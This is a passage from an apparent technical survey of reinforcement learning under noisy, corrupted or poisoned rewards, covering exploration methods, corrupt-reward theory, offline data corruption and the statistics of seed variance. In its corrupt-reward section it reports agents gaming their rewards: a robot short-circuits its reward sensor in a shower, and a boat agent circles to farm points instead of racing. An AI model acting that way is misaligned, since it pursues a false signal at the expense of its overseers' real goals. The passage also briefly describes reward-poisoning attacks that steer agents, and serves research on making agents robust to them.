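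σ(t) = σ₀ × max(0, 1 − t / (λT))

Here T is the length of training and λ is the share of training that includes noise. With the default settings, σ₀ = 1 and λ = 0.3, the noise fades to zero over the first 30% of training. The agent then learns from rewards without added noise, so its final score does not measure how well it tolerates noise that lasts throughout training.

PPO draws new noise at every step. SAC stores each draw in the replay buffer with its step and scales the draw down whenever it reuses that step. The printed formula for this scaling, max(0, ε − εt/(λT)), does not match the text's description and is probably a misprint. A draw of −1 would become 0 for the first 30% of training, then turn positive and grow to 2.3 by the end. If the code contains the same error, the SAC agents received a growing positive bonus instead of fading zero-mean noise.

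Ma and colleagues tested RRP on nine robot tasks with five seeds. Each task had a sparse version, which gives a reward of 1 when the robot meets a goal condition and 0 otherwise, and a dense version, which rewards gradual progress. In RobotPush, for example, an arm has to push a block to within 0.05 units of a target. The table shows the final agents' average return over 100 tests. ExploRS, a more elaborate method, combines a learned reward with a bonus for unfamiliar states.

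| Task | Reward | PPO | PPO with RRP | SAC | SAC with RRP | ExploRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheetahFar | Sparse | 22.4 | 101.4 | 4.8 | 124.0 | 120.6 |
| RobotPush | Sparse | 0.0 | 40.3 | 0.0 | 75.6 | 78.0 |
| RobotSlide | Sparse | 0.1 | 17.8 | 0.0 | 15.3 | 17.4 |
| HandBlock | Sparse | 0.0 | 60.3 | 0.3 | 68.3 | 70.5 |
| CheetahFar | Dense | 298 | 487 | 291 | 583 | 402 |
| RobotPush | Dense | 12.4 | 17.4 | 13.4 | 18.1 | 19.9 |
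| RobotPick | Dense | 0.1 | 21.9 | 0.1 | 19.0 | 23.5 |
| HandPen | Dense | 114 | 130 | 100 | 124 | 140 |

RRP raised the score in all 36 comparisons (nine tasks, two kinds of reward and two algorithms). The gains were largest with sparse rewards, where agents without RRP often scored close to zero. Chance cannot explain this pattern, but the individual scores are less certain. Most of the reported deviations are exactly 0.00 and a few in the appendix are infinite, so they can't be realistic estimates of the variation between seeds.

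Adding noise mattered more than how much was added. Ma and colleagues tried σ₀² = 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and λ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Every version beat the plain agent, which had no added noise, on every sparse-reward task. On dense-reward tasks, four of the 72 results with non-default settings fell below the plain agent. Some scores still varied a lot between settings. For example, PPO scored 5.0, 17.8 and 9.7 in sparse RobotSlide as σ₀² rose. They did not test noise that stays constant to the end of training.

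A version of Mountain Car shows how noise could help an agent leave a local optimum. The car gets +1 at the top of the hill and a penalty proportional to the force it uses. Plain SAC learned to apply no force, so it avoided the penalty but never reached the top. SAC with RRP visited more of the valley, found the top and learned to go there.

When rewards are sparse, noise may help by acting much like a random search through networks. While all rewards are zero, the agent gets little signal about how to change its behaviour. Noise changes the network's weights, so the agent tries different behaviours until one earns a true reward. SAC could also benefit from overestimation, which makes it try actions whose values noise has raised.

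Even so, such large gains from simple noise are surprising. NoisyNet, which adds noise to the network's weights, scored below 13 on all nine sparse tasks and below 1 on six of them. If random changes to the weights were enough, it should have done better. Ma and colleagues used recommended settings for the other methods or tuned them, but do not report how much tuning each received. An independent comparison with equal tuning would help rule out weak baselines as an explanation for the gains. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that RRP usually learns more slowly than methods that seek out novelty, and that it struggles when rewards are extremely rare or tasks extremely long.

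### The argument from variance

Ma and colleagues support the method with a proof that noise increases the variety of an agent's behaviour. It starts with one update of a network f with weights θ, learning rate α and a batch of B examples. If noise ε_i changes the target for input x_i, the weights receive this extra change:

extra change in θ = (α / B) × the sum of J(x_i)ᵀ ε_i over the batch

J(x_i) describes how the network's output for x_i responds to each weight. The noise averages zero, so the expected output doesn't change, but the outputs vary more between inputs, with the added variance proportional to α²σ². Ma and colleagues argue that more varied value estimates lead to more varied policies, which lead to more varied paths through the environment.

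The step from more varied value estimates to more varied actions does not always hold. Their proof for DQN assumes a softmax policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value. If two actions have equal estimates, the agent picks each of them half the time. If noise raises one estimate by 2, the estimates vary more, but the agent's actions vary less because it picks that action 88% of the time. Noise may still favour different actions after different updates, which would make behaviour more varied over the whole of training, but the proof doesn't establish this or show that the effect is large enough to matter.

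### Fresh noise and fixed perturbations

An agent usually has to follow one plan for many steps to reach a distant reward. Suppose it starts in the middle of a corridor, ten steps from either end, and an episode lasts ten steps. The right end gives a reward of 1, but the agent has not found it yet, so every reward it has seen is 0.

If the agent draws one imaginary reward for each end at the start of an episode and heads for the end with the larger one, it reaches the right end in half of its episodes. If it instead draws new rewards before every step, it keeps changing direction and moves right ten times in a row only once in 1,024 episodes, so only the fixed draw gives sustained exploration.

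Fresh noise in the observed reward affects behaviour even less directly, because the agent must first learn from it. Most of its effect averages out over many observations, but some can last for a while because each update changes the network's weights, which the agent then uses for many steps. PPO with RRP must rely on this lasting effect, although nothing makes it larger in situations the agent knows little about.

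| Method | When the perturbation changes | How it goes away |
|---|---|---|
| RRP with PPO | At every step | On a fixed schedule |
| RRP with SAC | Once per stored step, then reused | On a fixed schedule |
| Randomised value functions | Once per episode | As the agent collects data |
| Reward randomisation | Once per training run | When the agent switches to the true reward |

### Randomised value functions

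Randomised value functions use noise that stays fixed throughout each episode. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) presents the standard algorithm, randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), as a way to explore large tasks efficiently.

In a small task, the agent first uses its data to estimate the average reward R̂ and the chance of each next state. Before each episode, it adds a random number w to every estimated reward:

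perturbed reward = R̂(s, a) + w(h, s, a)

The random number added to the reward depends on the state s, the action a and the step h within the episode. The agent computes the best policy for these perturbed rewards and follows it for the whole episode. It needs no further randomness, because the next episode begins with new numbers and usually a different policy.

A common choice is to make the variance of w proportional to 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state at that step. After 99 tries, the standard deviation is a tenth of its original size. The agent therefore often tries unfamiliar actions, while its choices among familiar ones depend mostly on the real data. According to *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019), the noise has to be large enough to dominate the errors in the agent's estimates.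 If it is too small, a few unlucky early rewards can make the agent avoid a good action for a long time.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), a survey, compares RLSVI with UCBVI, which adds a positive bonus to the estimated rewards instead of random noise. The survey describes proofs that RLSVI comes close to the best possible total reward in small tasks, and reports that it beats simple strategies such as occasionally taking a random action.

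A neural network has no table of rewards to perturb, so in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) the agent fits its values to a randomly altered copy of its stored data. The agent also draws random prior estimates and pulls the fitted values towards them, so that its estimates still vary where it has no data. The 2014 paper suggests training on random resamples of the data instead, as Bootstrapped DQN does.

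Methods such as randomized least-squares value iteration (RLSVI) give the clearest evidence that reward noise can improve exploration, because they are supported by proofs, which don't depend on lucky seeds or badly tuned baselines. But RLSVI keeps the observed rewards intact and adds noise only to the copy it uses for planning, whereas an agent with a faulty sensor has only the noisy rewards.

### Reward randomisation in games

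Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) keep each perturbation for much longer in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*. They train agents under many randomly chosen reward functions to find different strategies for multiplayer games.

A simple example is the stag hunt. Two hunters each earn 4 if both hunt the stag. A hunter who goes for a hare earns 3 if the other hunts the stag and 1 if both choose hares, while a hunter who goes for the stag alone loses 10. If the other player hunts the stag with probability p, the expected rewards are:

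stag: 4p − 10(1 − p) = 14p − 10

hare: 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1

The stag is better only if p is above 11/12, or about 92%. Two beginners who choose at random soon learn to hunt hares and earn 1 each, although they could earn 4.

Suppose a random reward function changes the reward for hunting the stag alone from −10 to +2. Hunting the stag then earns 2p + 2, which is always more than hunting the hare earns, so both players learn to hunt the stag. If the true rewards are then restored, neither player has a reason to switch, because hunting a hare instead would lower that player's reward from 4 to 3.

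Tang and colleagues tested their algorithm, Reward-Randomized Policy Gradient, in grid-world games and in Agar.io, an online game in which players grow by absorbing smaller ones. Standard training, even with advanced exploration methods, always settled on the same strategy, which gave every player a worse result. Training with randomised rewards found several distinct strategies. Further training of the best one raised the players' rewards, and an agent trained against the whole set learned to adapt to different players.

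In such games, the benefit comes from escaping a poor local optimum. Fresh zero-mean noise would not help the agent escape in the same way, because it leaves the average penalty for hunting alone at −10. The method also needs the true reward to identify the best strategy at the end, so it could not work if the agent saw only corrupted rewards.

### Separating the explanations

An experiment on Hopper could separate the four possible causes of a gain. It should first rerun clean and noisy PPO with new seeds, because the other comparisons have little value if the gap disappears. Both versions should then receive the same amount of tuning, including the learning rate and any bonus for random actions. If clean PPO then matches noisy PPO, the original baseline was badly tuned.

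The experimenter could test whether noise helps agents escape a local optimum by saving clean agents stuck near 1,000 and continuing to train several copies of each, half of them with noise. If the noisy copies improve more often, noise helps. Adding noise only at the start of other runs would show whether it also prevents agents from getting stuck.

If reward noise helps by increasing exploration, it should improve the data the agent collects. An experimenter could test this with two SAC agents that share a replay buffer. One acts and learns from noisy rewards, while the other never acts and learns from the same steps with the true rewards. A second pair would do the same without noise. If the passive agent does better in the noisy pair than in the clean one, the noise led to more useful data. If only the acting agent benefits, the noise probably helped by changing the updates. Repeating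 the test with noise that stays fixed for an episode would show whether sustained exploration helps more than fresh noise of the same size.

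## Reward errors that depend on the state or are chosen to do harm

An agent that tolerates heavy random noise can still fail if the reward is always wrong in one state, because visiting that state more often does not average out the error.

Suppose an agent can stay in any of 100 states. One has a true reward of 0.9, one has a reward of 0 and the rest have 0.5. If every reward carries fresh Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, then after 100 visits to each state the averages are accurate to about 0.05, and the agent finds the best state. Now suppose there is no noise, but the sensor in the state worth 0 is broken and always shows 1. The mean squared error across all states is 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the noise. Yet the agent settles in that state and earns nothing, so an error that affected about 1% of its steps during exploration affects nearly all of them afterwards.

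The confusion matrices in earlier experiments do not cover this case, because they apply the same error probabilities in every state.

### Corrupt reward decision processes

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe such errors with a corrupt reward Markov decision process. This is an ordinary task with true rewards between 0 and 1, plus a corruption function C that can differ from state to state:

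r̃(s) = C_s(r(s))

In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves rewards unchanged elsewhere. Errors can also arise without a faulty sensor. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. It scored about 20% more than a winning strategy would have, but lost every race.

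Without some assumption about where the errors are, no agent can do well. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 for baking cakes. Both observations may be correct, or both may be wrong, with cakes worth 1 and the shower 0. The robot sees the same rewards in either case, so it behaves the same way. If it spends a share p of its time in the shower and the rest baking, it earns p per step in one case and 1 − p in the other, and the smaller of these can't exceed one half. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that if every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any agent is at least half that of the worst possible agent (a "no free lunch" theorem).

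In a much easier version of the problem, only a few states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. An agent that maximises observed reward can still do badly, because the state that looks best may be a corrupt one. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its average loss can reach 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. More surprisingly, so can the loss of an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. Each state is the only source of information about its own reward, so the agent can't detect a false reward from what it observes in other states.

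The problem becomes solvable if the agent can learn about a state's reward from other states, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether showering is useful. If at most q states give false information, more than 2q sources are enough, since a majority of them must be right. One source known to be reliable is also enough.

### Choosing at random among good states

When no such cross-checks are available, Everitt and colleagues suggest a quantilising agent. It visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Suppose that at most q of the |S| states are corrupt, and that at least a share 1 − δ of all states have rewards of δ or more. The agent then chooses from at least (1 − δ)|S| states, so its average true reward is at least:

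δ × (1 − q / [(1 − δ)|S|])

This guarantee is highest at δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), where it equals (1 − √(q/|S|))². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the guarantee is about 0.94.

They tested the idea in a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and its empty tiles were worth 0.1. Each agent trained for a million steps in each of 100 runs. The table gives the average true reward per step. The last row is the calculated reward for an agent that chooses evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt one.

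| Agent | 1 goal | 2 goals | 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random actions | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Even choice (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, but its observed reward did not show this. With four goals, it observed a reward of 0.92 per step, about the same as the quantilising agents did, while their true reward was around 0.7.

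With two or four goals, the quantilising agents did about as well as expected if they chose evenly among the allowed tiles. With one goal, they did much worse at δ = 0.5 and 0.8, although all three thresholds allow the same two tiles. The gap is too large to be due to chance over 100 runs, so the agent in the code probably did not choose evenly. Results also varied widely between runs because each agent committed to a single tile.

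Ordinary random exploration does not give the same protection. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to a corrupt state. A random action nearly always leads to the corrupt state, while an agent that chooses between the two states at random picks the good one half the time. But the quantilising agent needs good states to outnumber corrupt ones, and Everitt and colleagues say their version for more general tasks needs too much data and computation to be practical.

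### Robust Gymnasium's reward tests

Most measurements on deep agents concern much milder errors. Gu and colleagues used Robust Gymnasium to add zero-mean Gaussian noise to the rewards in HalfCheetah, with three seeds per agent and three million training steps. PPO trained with the noise seemed to do better than ordinary PPO when tested without it, while SAC's performance declined. They show the results only as curves and give the higher of PPO's two noise levels as σ = 0.5 in one place and 0.15 in another.

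Even noise with σ = 0.5 is small relative to the reward here. Chen and colleagues' PPO agent earned about 2.6 per step on HalfCheetah when trained without noise, which would make the noise-to-reward ratio about 0.2. PPO's tolerance is therefore unsurprising, and since the noise was independent of the state, the result is not evidence of how PPO handles systematic errors.

Gu and colleagues also tested a version of HalfCheetah in which two agents each control part of the robot, using five seeds. Two multi-agent versions of PPO performed worse when both agents received noisy rewards, and the drop was smaller when only one did. The benchmark also has an adversarial mode, in which a language model chooses the disturbance, but they tested it on the agent's observations, not its rewards.

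### Corrupted rewards in recorded data

In offline learning, a false reward stays in the dataset throughout training. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, corrupted 30% of the rewards in the medium-replay datasets for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. They replaced these rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30 in the "random" condition and reversed their sign in the "adversarial" condition. The table shows scores averaged over the three simulated robots, with four seeds each. Random play scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

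| Algorithm | Random values | Reversed signs |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| EDAC | 15.2 | 39.6 |
| MSG | 20.3 | 26.6 |
| SQL | 42.6 | 59.6 |
| CQL | 57.6 | 38.3 |
| IQL | 59.1 | 57.8 |
| RIQL | 70.5 | 65.0 |

With random reward values, EDAC and MSG did worse than behaviour cloning, which serves as a control because it ignores rewards. Both algorithms train many value networks and choose actions with high estimated values, taking into account disagreement between the networks. On Walker2d, Yang and colleagues found both highly sensitive even when only 10% of rewards were corrupt.

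IQL (implicit Q-learning) and SQL instead copy recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher estimated advantages. A false reward can change an action's weight, but it can't easily lead the agent to an unrecorded action. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by letting IQL's policy follow the value estimates directly. When they also corrupted the states, actions and transitions, the modified agent's score fell to nearly zero. Some of IQL's robustness may still come from the data, as it did for ATAC with zero rewards.

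RIQL is Yang and colleagues' improved version of IQL. Its main change is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so an extreme target affects the network less. It also combines several value estimates and normalises the agent's observations. RIQL had the highest average in both conditions, but part of its lead may come from tuning, because they chose some of its settings separately for each robot and type of corruption while keeping IQL's main settings fixed.

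They report that every algorithm lost more on average under adversarial corruption than under random corruption, but those averages include corrupted states, actions and transitions as well as rewards. When only rewards were corrupted, three of the six algorithms that use rewards did better with reversed signs than with random replacements. One reason is that a random replacement typically changes a reward by about 17, while reversing a reward of 2 or 3 changes it by only 4 to 6.

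Yang and colleagues also picked the reversed rewards at random, without targeting any behaviour. The average observed reward is therefore 0.4 times the true one everywhere, or 0.7 times for the random values. Neither change makes a bad policy look better than a good one on average, so the comparison does not measure the difference between random and targeted errors.

The extra loss that corruption causes in IQL is provably at most proportional to √(ζ/N), where ζ is the total amount of corruption and N is the number of recorded steps. If a fixed share of the data is corrupt, ζ grows in proportion to N, so the bound does not shrink as more data arrive.

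Later studies keep much of this design. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) uses the same two rules for rewards, and *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) also reverses signs at random. Both use large random errors because small ones often have little effect on offline agents. *ADG* (2025) keeps the 30% rate and four seeds but also cuts some datasets to as little as 1% of their size, because earlier work found that corruption does more harm when data are scarce.

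### Extra reward for the wrong behaviour

Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested an error that depends on what the agent does. During training, they added about 3 to the reward whenever the true reward was zero or negative and left positive rewards unchanged, so a robot that stood still or moved backwards could appear to do well. They scored the agents on the true reward, with five seeds.

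The baseline was PPO with an entropy bonus, which can also be interpreted as training for the worst case among similar reward functions. The new method removes differences between reward functions that cannot affect behaviour. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward changes the discounted return by −Φ(s₀), because the other terms cancel. The starting state s₀ does not depend on the policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The method learns such a function, subtracts its contribution from the rewards, and trains PPO as usual.

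| Robot | Baseline, clean | Baseline, shifted | New method, clean | New method, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,905 | 1,187 | 3,215 | 2,288 |
| Walker2d | 2,862 | −260 | 3,386 | −188 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,387 | −314 | 1,626 | −138 |
| Humanoid | 463 | 379 | 506 | 446 |

HalfCheetah shows why the error was so harmful. The clean baseline earned about 1.4 per step by running. A robot that barely moves has a true reward just below zero, but the reward it observes is almost 3, about twice what the baseline earned. The final scores of −0.1 to −0.3 per step are consistent with a robot that has learned to hardly move. A very fast runner could earn more than 3 per step, but the agent would first have to run at slower speeds that appear worse than standing still. The error probably did less harm in Humanoid because the robot there earns 5 per step for staying upright, so its reward is seldom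 negative.

Chen and colleagues' PPO lost only about 6% on HalfCheetah under independent noise with σ = 2. The shift of 3 is not much larger, and it would never affect a robot that runs forward, yet it kept the agents from learning anything about running. The algorithms and training lengths differ, so this is not a controlled comparison. A controlled comparison would give a second agent the same errors in random order. Those errors should do far less harm on HalfCheetah because they would no longer favour standing still.

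The new method clearly helped on Hopper, where it kept 71% of its clean score while the baseline kept 41%. A version with a random, untrained Φ scored only 1,252, so the benefit came from what the method learned. Both agents failed on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. With a different worst-case objective, both did better on Walker2d, but each kept only about a fifth of its clean score. The method can't undo the shift, which changes the ranking of policies. Liu and colleagues found that the method also raised scores with clean rewards, so it may partly work by making learning easier.

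### Changes chosen by an attacker

An attacker can choose errors to produce a particular behaviour. Studies of such attacks usually limit the change to each reward and the total change across all rewards. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also limits the change per episode in its experiments. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the attacker knew neither the learning algorithm nor how the environment worked. Deep agents still mostly chose the attacker's target actions, even when the limit on total change was slightly lower than the attack required.

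How much an attacker has to change the rewards depends on the task. If one action earns 1 and another 0.9, a constant error of slightly more than 0.1 reverses their order, although an agent could find the better action under independent noise with σ = 1 after a few hundred tries of each. If the second action earns 0, the error has to exceed 1. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) derive exact conditions under which an attacker can steer the agent with small changes to the rewards, for tasks whose rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features. They prove that some of these tasks resist such attacks even if the agent uses a standard algorithm with no defences. They also approximated deep reinforcement learning environments as linear tasks, and their conditions distinguished the vulnerable environments from the robust ones.

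## Seed variance and statistical power

A noise experiment compares averages over a handful of training runs, and those averages would change with new seeds. Many of the noise studies trained only three to five agents per condition, which is enough to detect a collapse in performance but not a moderate loss.

### How far runs drift apart

The seed sets the network's starting weights, the agent's random actions and often the starting positions in the environment. In a noise experiment, it usually sets the reward errors too. These differences matter more because each agent learns from data it collects itself. If one Hopper agent happens to hop forward early and another learns to stand still, they gather different experience and may never reach similar scores.

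Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained ten agents on HalfCheetah with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, and changed only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016 for the difference between the groups. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there is no real difference, and researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. The difference met that threshold by chance, since the groups differed only in their seeds.

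The test doesn't show how often this happens. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and comparing the five best with the five worst would typically give a p-value of about 0.003 even if the scores were normally distributed. Henderson and colleagues criticise a similar practice, in which some researchers publish only their best runs. The best five of ten runs average about 0.74 standard deviations above the mean of all ten.

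*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) reports similar gaps between five-run averages for both TRPO and DDPG, and notes that several codebases include tools for finding the best seed. In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer compared two agents with the same true performance on HalfCheetah, using five seeds for each. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, still gave p = 0.031, and a 95% confidence interval put the difference between 259 and 1,564 points.

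Comparing averages without any statistical test is worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found a false-positive rate above 50% for such comparisons with five runs per task on Atari 100k, a benchmark with very short training. The survey misstates which algorithms Henderson and colleagues tested, so its exact figure may be unreliable, but a rate near 50% is plausible because a new agent that is only as good as the old one will still have the higher average about half the time.

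Error bars from a few runs can mislead too. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained each agent with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval shrank from about 90% of the mean score at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five. But on two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. On the hardest tasks, the half-width was still about 30% of the mean with 20 seeds because some agents never learned a useful policy.

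### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs needed depends on the spread, the standard deviation of the final scores across seeds. Chen and colleagues publish standard errors, which give the spread when multiplied by the square root of the number of runs. For PPO under Gaussian noise, the spread was 13% to 21% of the mean score on Hopper, 23% to 37% on Walker2d and 36% to 43% on HalfCheetah. Henderson and colleagues' five PPO runs on HalfCheetah had a spread of 33%. For a rough calculation, 30% is therefore reasonable.

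Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the standard formula is:

runs per condition = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread / drop)² ≈ 15.7 × (spread / drop)²

With a spread of 30% and a true drop of 20%, the formula gives 15.7 × 1.5² = 35.3, or 36 runs with noise and 36 without. Halving the drop to 10% quadruples the number of runs required. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies the same formula to scores with a spread of about 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points requires 16 seeds per condition, 3 points requires 44, and 2 points requires 99.

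For three runs per condition, the same formula gives a smallest detectable drop of 69%. The formula treats the spread as known, but a t-test estimates it from the same few runs, which raises the figure to about 90%. The table applies the t-test calculation to the main noise studies, assuming a spread of 30% of the clean score in both conditions.

| Study | Experiment | Runs per condition | Smallest drop detected with 80% power |
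|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Flipped rewards, most scores | 3 | about 90% |
| Romoff and colleagues | Atari | 3 | about 90% |
| Osband and colleagues | bsuite, each noise level | 4 | 71% |
| Romoff and colleagues | MuJoCo | 10 | 40% |
| Chen and colleagues | Gaussian noise and random replacement | 20 | 27% |
| Chen and colleagues | Confusion matrices | 50 | 17% |
| Lan and colleagues | Mountain Car | 100 | 12% |

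Wang and colleagues used ten runs for their main CartPole learning curves and report both three and six runs for the Pendulum curves. Liu and colleagues used five seeds in 2026, so seed counts have not risen steadily since Wang and colleagues' work.

Some tasks need more runs than the table suggests. In Chen and colleagues' CartPole experiments, DQN's spread was 47% to 67% of its mean, so even 50 runs could reliably detect only drops of about 27% or more. Testing each trained agent for more episodes doesn't solve this, because a hundred episodes measure one agent precisely but don't show how an agent trained with another seed would perform.

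Using the same seeds in every condition may increase statistical power. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), every variant of the agent uses the same 50 seeds, and each comparison averages the 50 differences between runs with matching seeds. If matching runs have a correlation of 0.5, this pairing halves the number of runs needed. The benefit could be small in a noise experiment, though, because a single changed reward alters the next update and everything the agent does afterwards. Experimenters can check the correlation in a small pilot.

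### Testing for tolerance

As Colas and colleagues point out, a non-significant result means only that there is not enough evidence of a difference. Noise may therefore harm an agent even when a test finds no significant difference between clean and noisy rewards. For example, if noise lowers the score by 30% and the spread across runs is also 30%, a t-test with three runs per condition would miss the loss about five times in six.

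Even with 20 runs, it can be unclear whether more noise lowers scores. Chen and colleagues' PPO scored 3,097 on HalfCheetah at σ = 1 and 2,453 at σ = 2, a fall of 21%. The difference is 1.9 standard errors (p of about 0.06), just short of significance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 1% to a loss of 43%, so we can't conclude that doubling the noise did no harm.

In an equivalence test, the researcher decides before the experiment how large a loss would still count as tolerance, for example 20% of the clean score. The null hypothesis is that the change is larger than this limit, rather than that there is no change. The researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −20% and +20%. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the method consists of two one-sided tests, one for each limit, each at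 the 5% level. If a gain would not matter, the researcher needs to test only the limit on losses.

On HalfCheetah at σ = 2, for example, PPO scored 168 points, or 6%, below its clean score of 2,621. The noisy average has a standard error of 217. Chen and colleagues don't give one for the clean average, but if it were the same, the difference would have a standard error of 307, and its 90% interval would run from a gain of 13% to a loss of 26%. The agent would then pass with a loss limit of 30% but not with one of 20%.

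Showing tolerance therefore takes at least as many runs as showing harm. With a spread of 30% and noise that has no effect, the test needs about 39 runs per condition for an 80% chance of success at a limit of 20%, and about 155 at a limit of 10%. If the noise lowers performance by 6%, the test needs about 57 runs per condition at a limit of 20%.

### How a gain of 2,044% arose

Percentages can make a result look much more certain than it is. Romoff and colleagues report that their reward estimator improved PPO on HalfCheetah by 2,044% when random values replaced 40% of the rewards. They calculated gains as:

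gain = (score with estimator − best baseline score) / |best baseline score − random-action score|

The estimator scored 368, the better of the two baselines scored −305, and random actions scored −272. The gain was therefore the estimator's 673-point lead over the baseline divided by only 33 points, the small amount by which the baseline fell below random actions.

A worse baseline score of −405 would have increased the estimator's lead to 773 points but reduced its percentage gain to 582%, because the baseline would have been further from the score of random actions. The result is also very sensitive to the choice of seeds. If the baseline runs had a standard deviation of only 200 points, the average of ten runs would have a standard error of 63, almost twice the denominator of the percentage.

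The retained score avoids this problem because it divides by the clean agent's improvement over random actions, which is 1,664 points here. On that scale, the better baseline retained −2% and the estimator retained 38%. The estimator did much better than the baseline but still lost more than half of PPO's improvement with clean rewards.

One extreme percentage can also dominate an average. Romoff and colleagues report an average gain of 557% over the four robots in this condition, but without the largest gain the average is 62%, from gains of 110%, 40% and 35%. Their Atari results have the same problem. In Pong at σ = 0.3, an improvement of about 5 points was a gain of 1,883% because the baseline was only 0.3 points above random play.

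The interquartile mean reduces the influence of such outliers by dropping the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averaging the rest. For the four robots, it is 75%. The survey reports that Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for comparing algorithms across runs and tasks. In noise experiments, however, it can hide failed runs, which may be the main effect of the noise. If eight of ten Hopper agents score 2,800 and two get stuck at 1,000, the mean is 2,440 but the interquartile mean is 2,800. A report that uses it should also give the share of runs that failed.

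### Findings that survive a small number of seeds

Three runs per game are enough to show convincingly that A2C collapses under strong Gaussian noise. Agents that learn almost nothing all score close to random play, so their scores vary little and the collapse is easier to detect than the table suggests. The reward estimator also improves the Breakout agents' scores at σ = 0.4 by far more than differences between seeds could explain.

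Agreement between tasks can make up for a small number of runs in each. At σ = 0.1, the plain agent scored lower than with clean rewards in all ten of Romoff and colleagues' tasks. If the noise had no effect, each task's score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 experiments. The size of the loss in any one task is much less certain. Detecting Hopper's 9% loss would take nearly 180 runs per condition if the spread between runs were 30%, and the experiment had ten.

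Wang and colleagues' main result on CartPole also holds up, because four of the five algorithms collapsed at a flip rate of 0.7, as the theory predicts. DQN's smaller decline from 187 to 173 between flip rates of 0.1 and 0.3 is weak evidence of harm, because detecting a drop of that size would take more than 600 runs if scores varied as much as in Chen and colleagues' version of the task. In Atari games, the 7% difference between using the known and estimated confusion matrices at ω = 0.1 is also too small to rank the two methods.

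Chen and colleagues' larger samples support finer comparisons. On HalfCheetah with six reward intervals and half of the rewards wrong, GDRC scored 2,392 and plain PPO 821, a gap of ten standard errors. Their count of 44 wins or ties in 48 settings is less precise. On HalfCheetah under mild noise, each average has a standard error of about 5%, which is as large as the margin for a tie. A method as good as a single rival would therefore fall short of a tie about a quarter of the time. Still, a method only as good as its rivals would usually win or tie in fewer than 44 of the 48 settings.

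Lan and colleagues' 100 runs leave little doubt that Q-learning failed on Mountain Car under the strongest noise. However, picking the best of five step sizes for each condition could have inflated the scores. If all five step sizes are equally good and the standard deviation across runs is 30% of the mean score, the highest of the five mean scores will, on average, be about 3.5% too high with 100 runs per step size and 20% too high with three.

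More seeds cannot remove differences between codebases. Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network size, and the average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. Settings also matter. In one *CRAX* task, lowering PPO's clipping limit from 0.3 to 0.1 raised three agents' scores from 25–34 to about 81, moving them ahead of a rival that had outscored them. Chen and colleagues' 50 seeds therefore give a precise measurement of their own version of PPO, but don't show how another version would perform under the same noise.

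### A reporting standard

The methodology papers and recent examples suggest the following practice for noise experiments:

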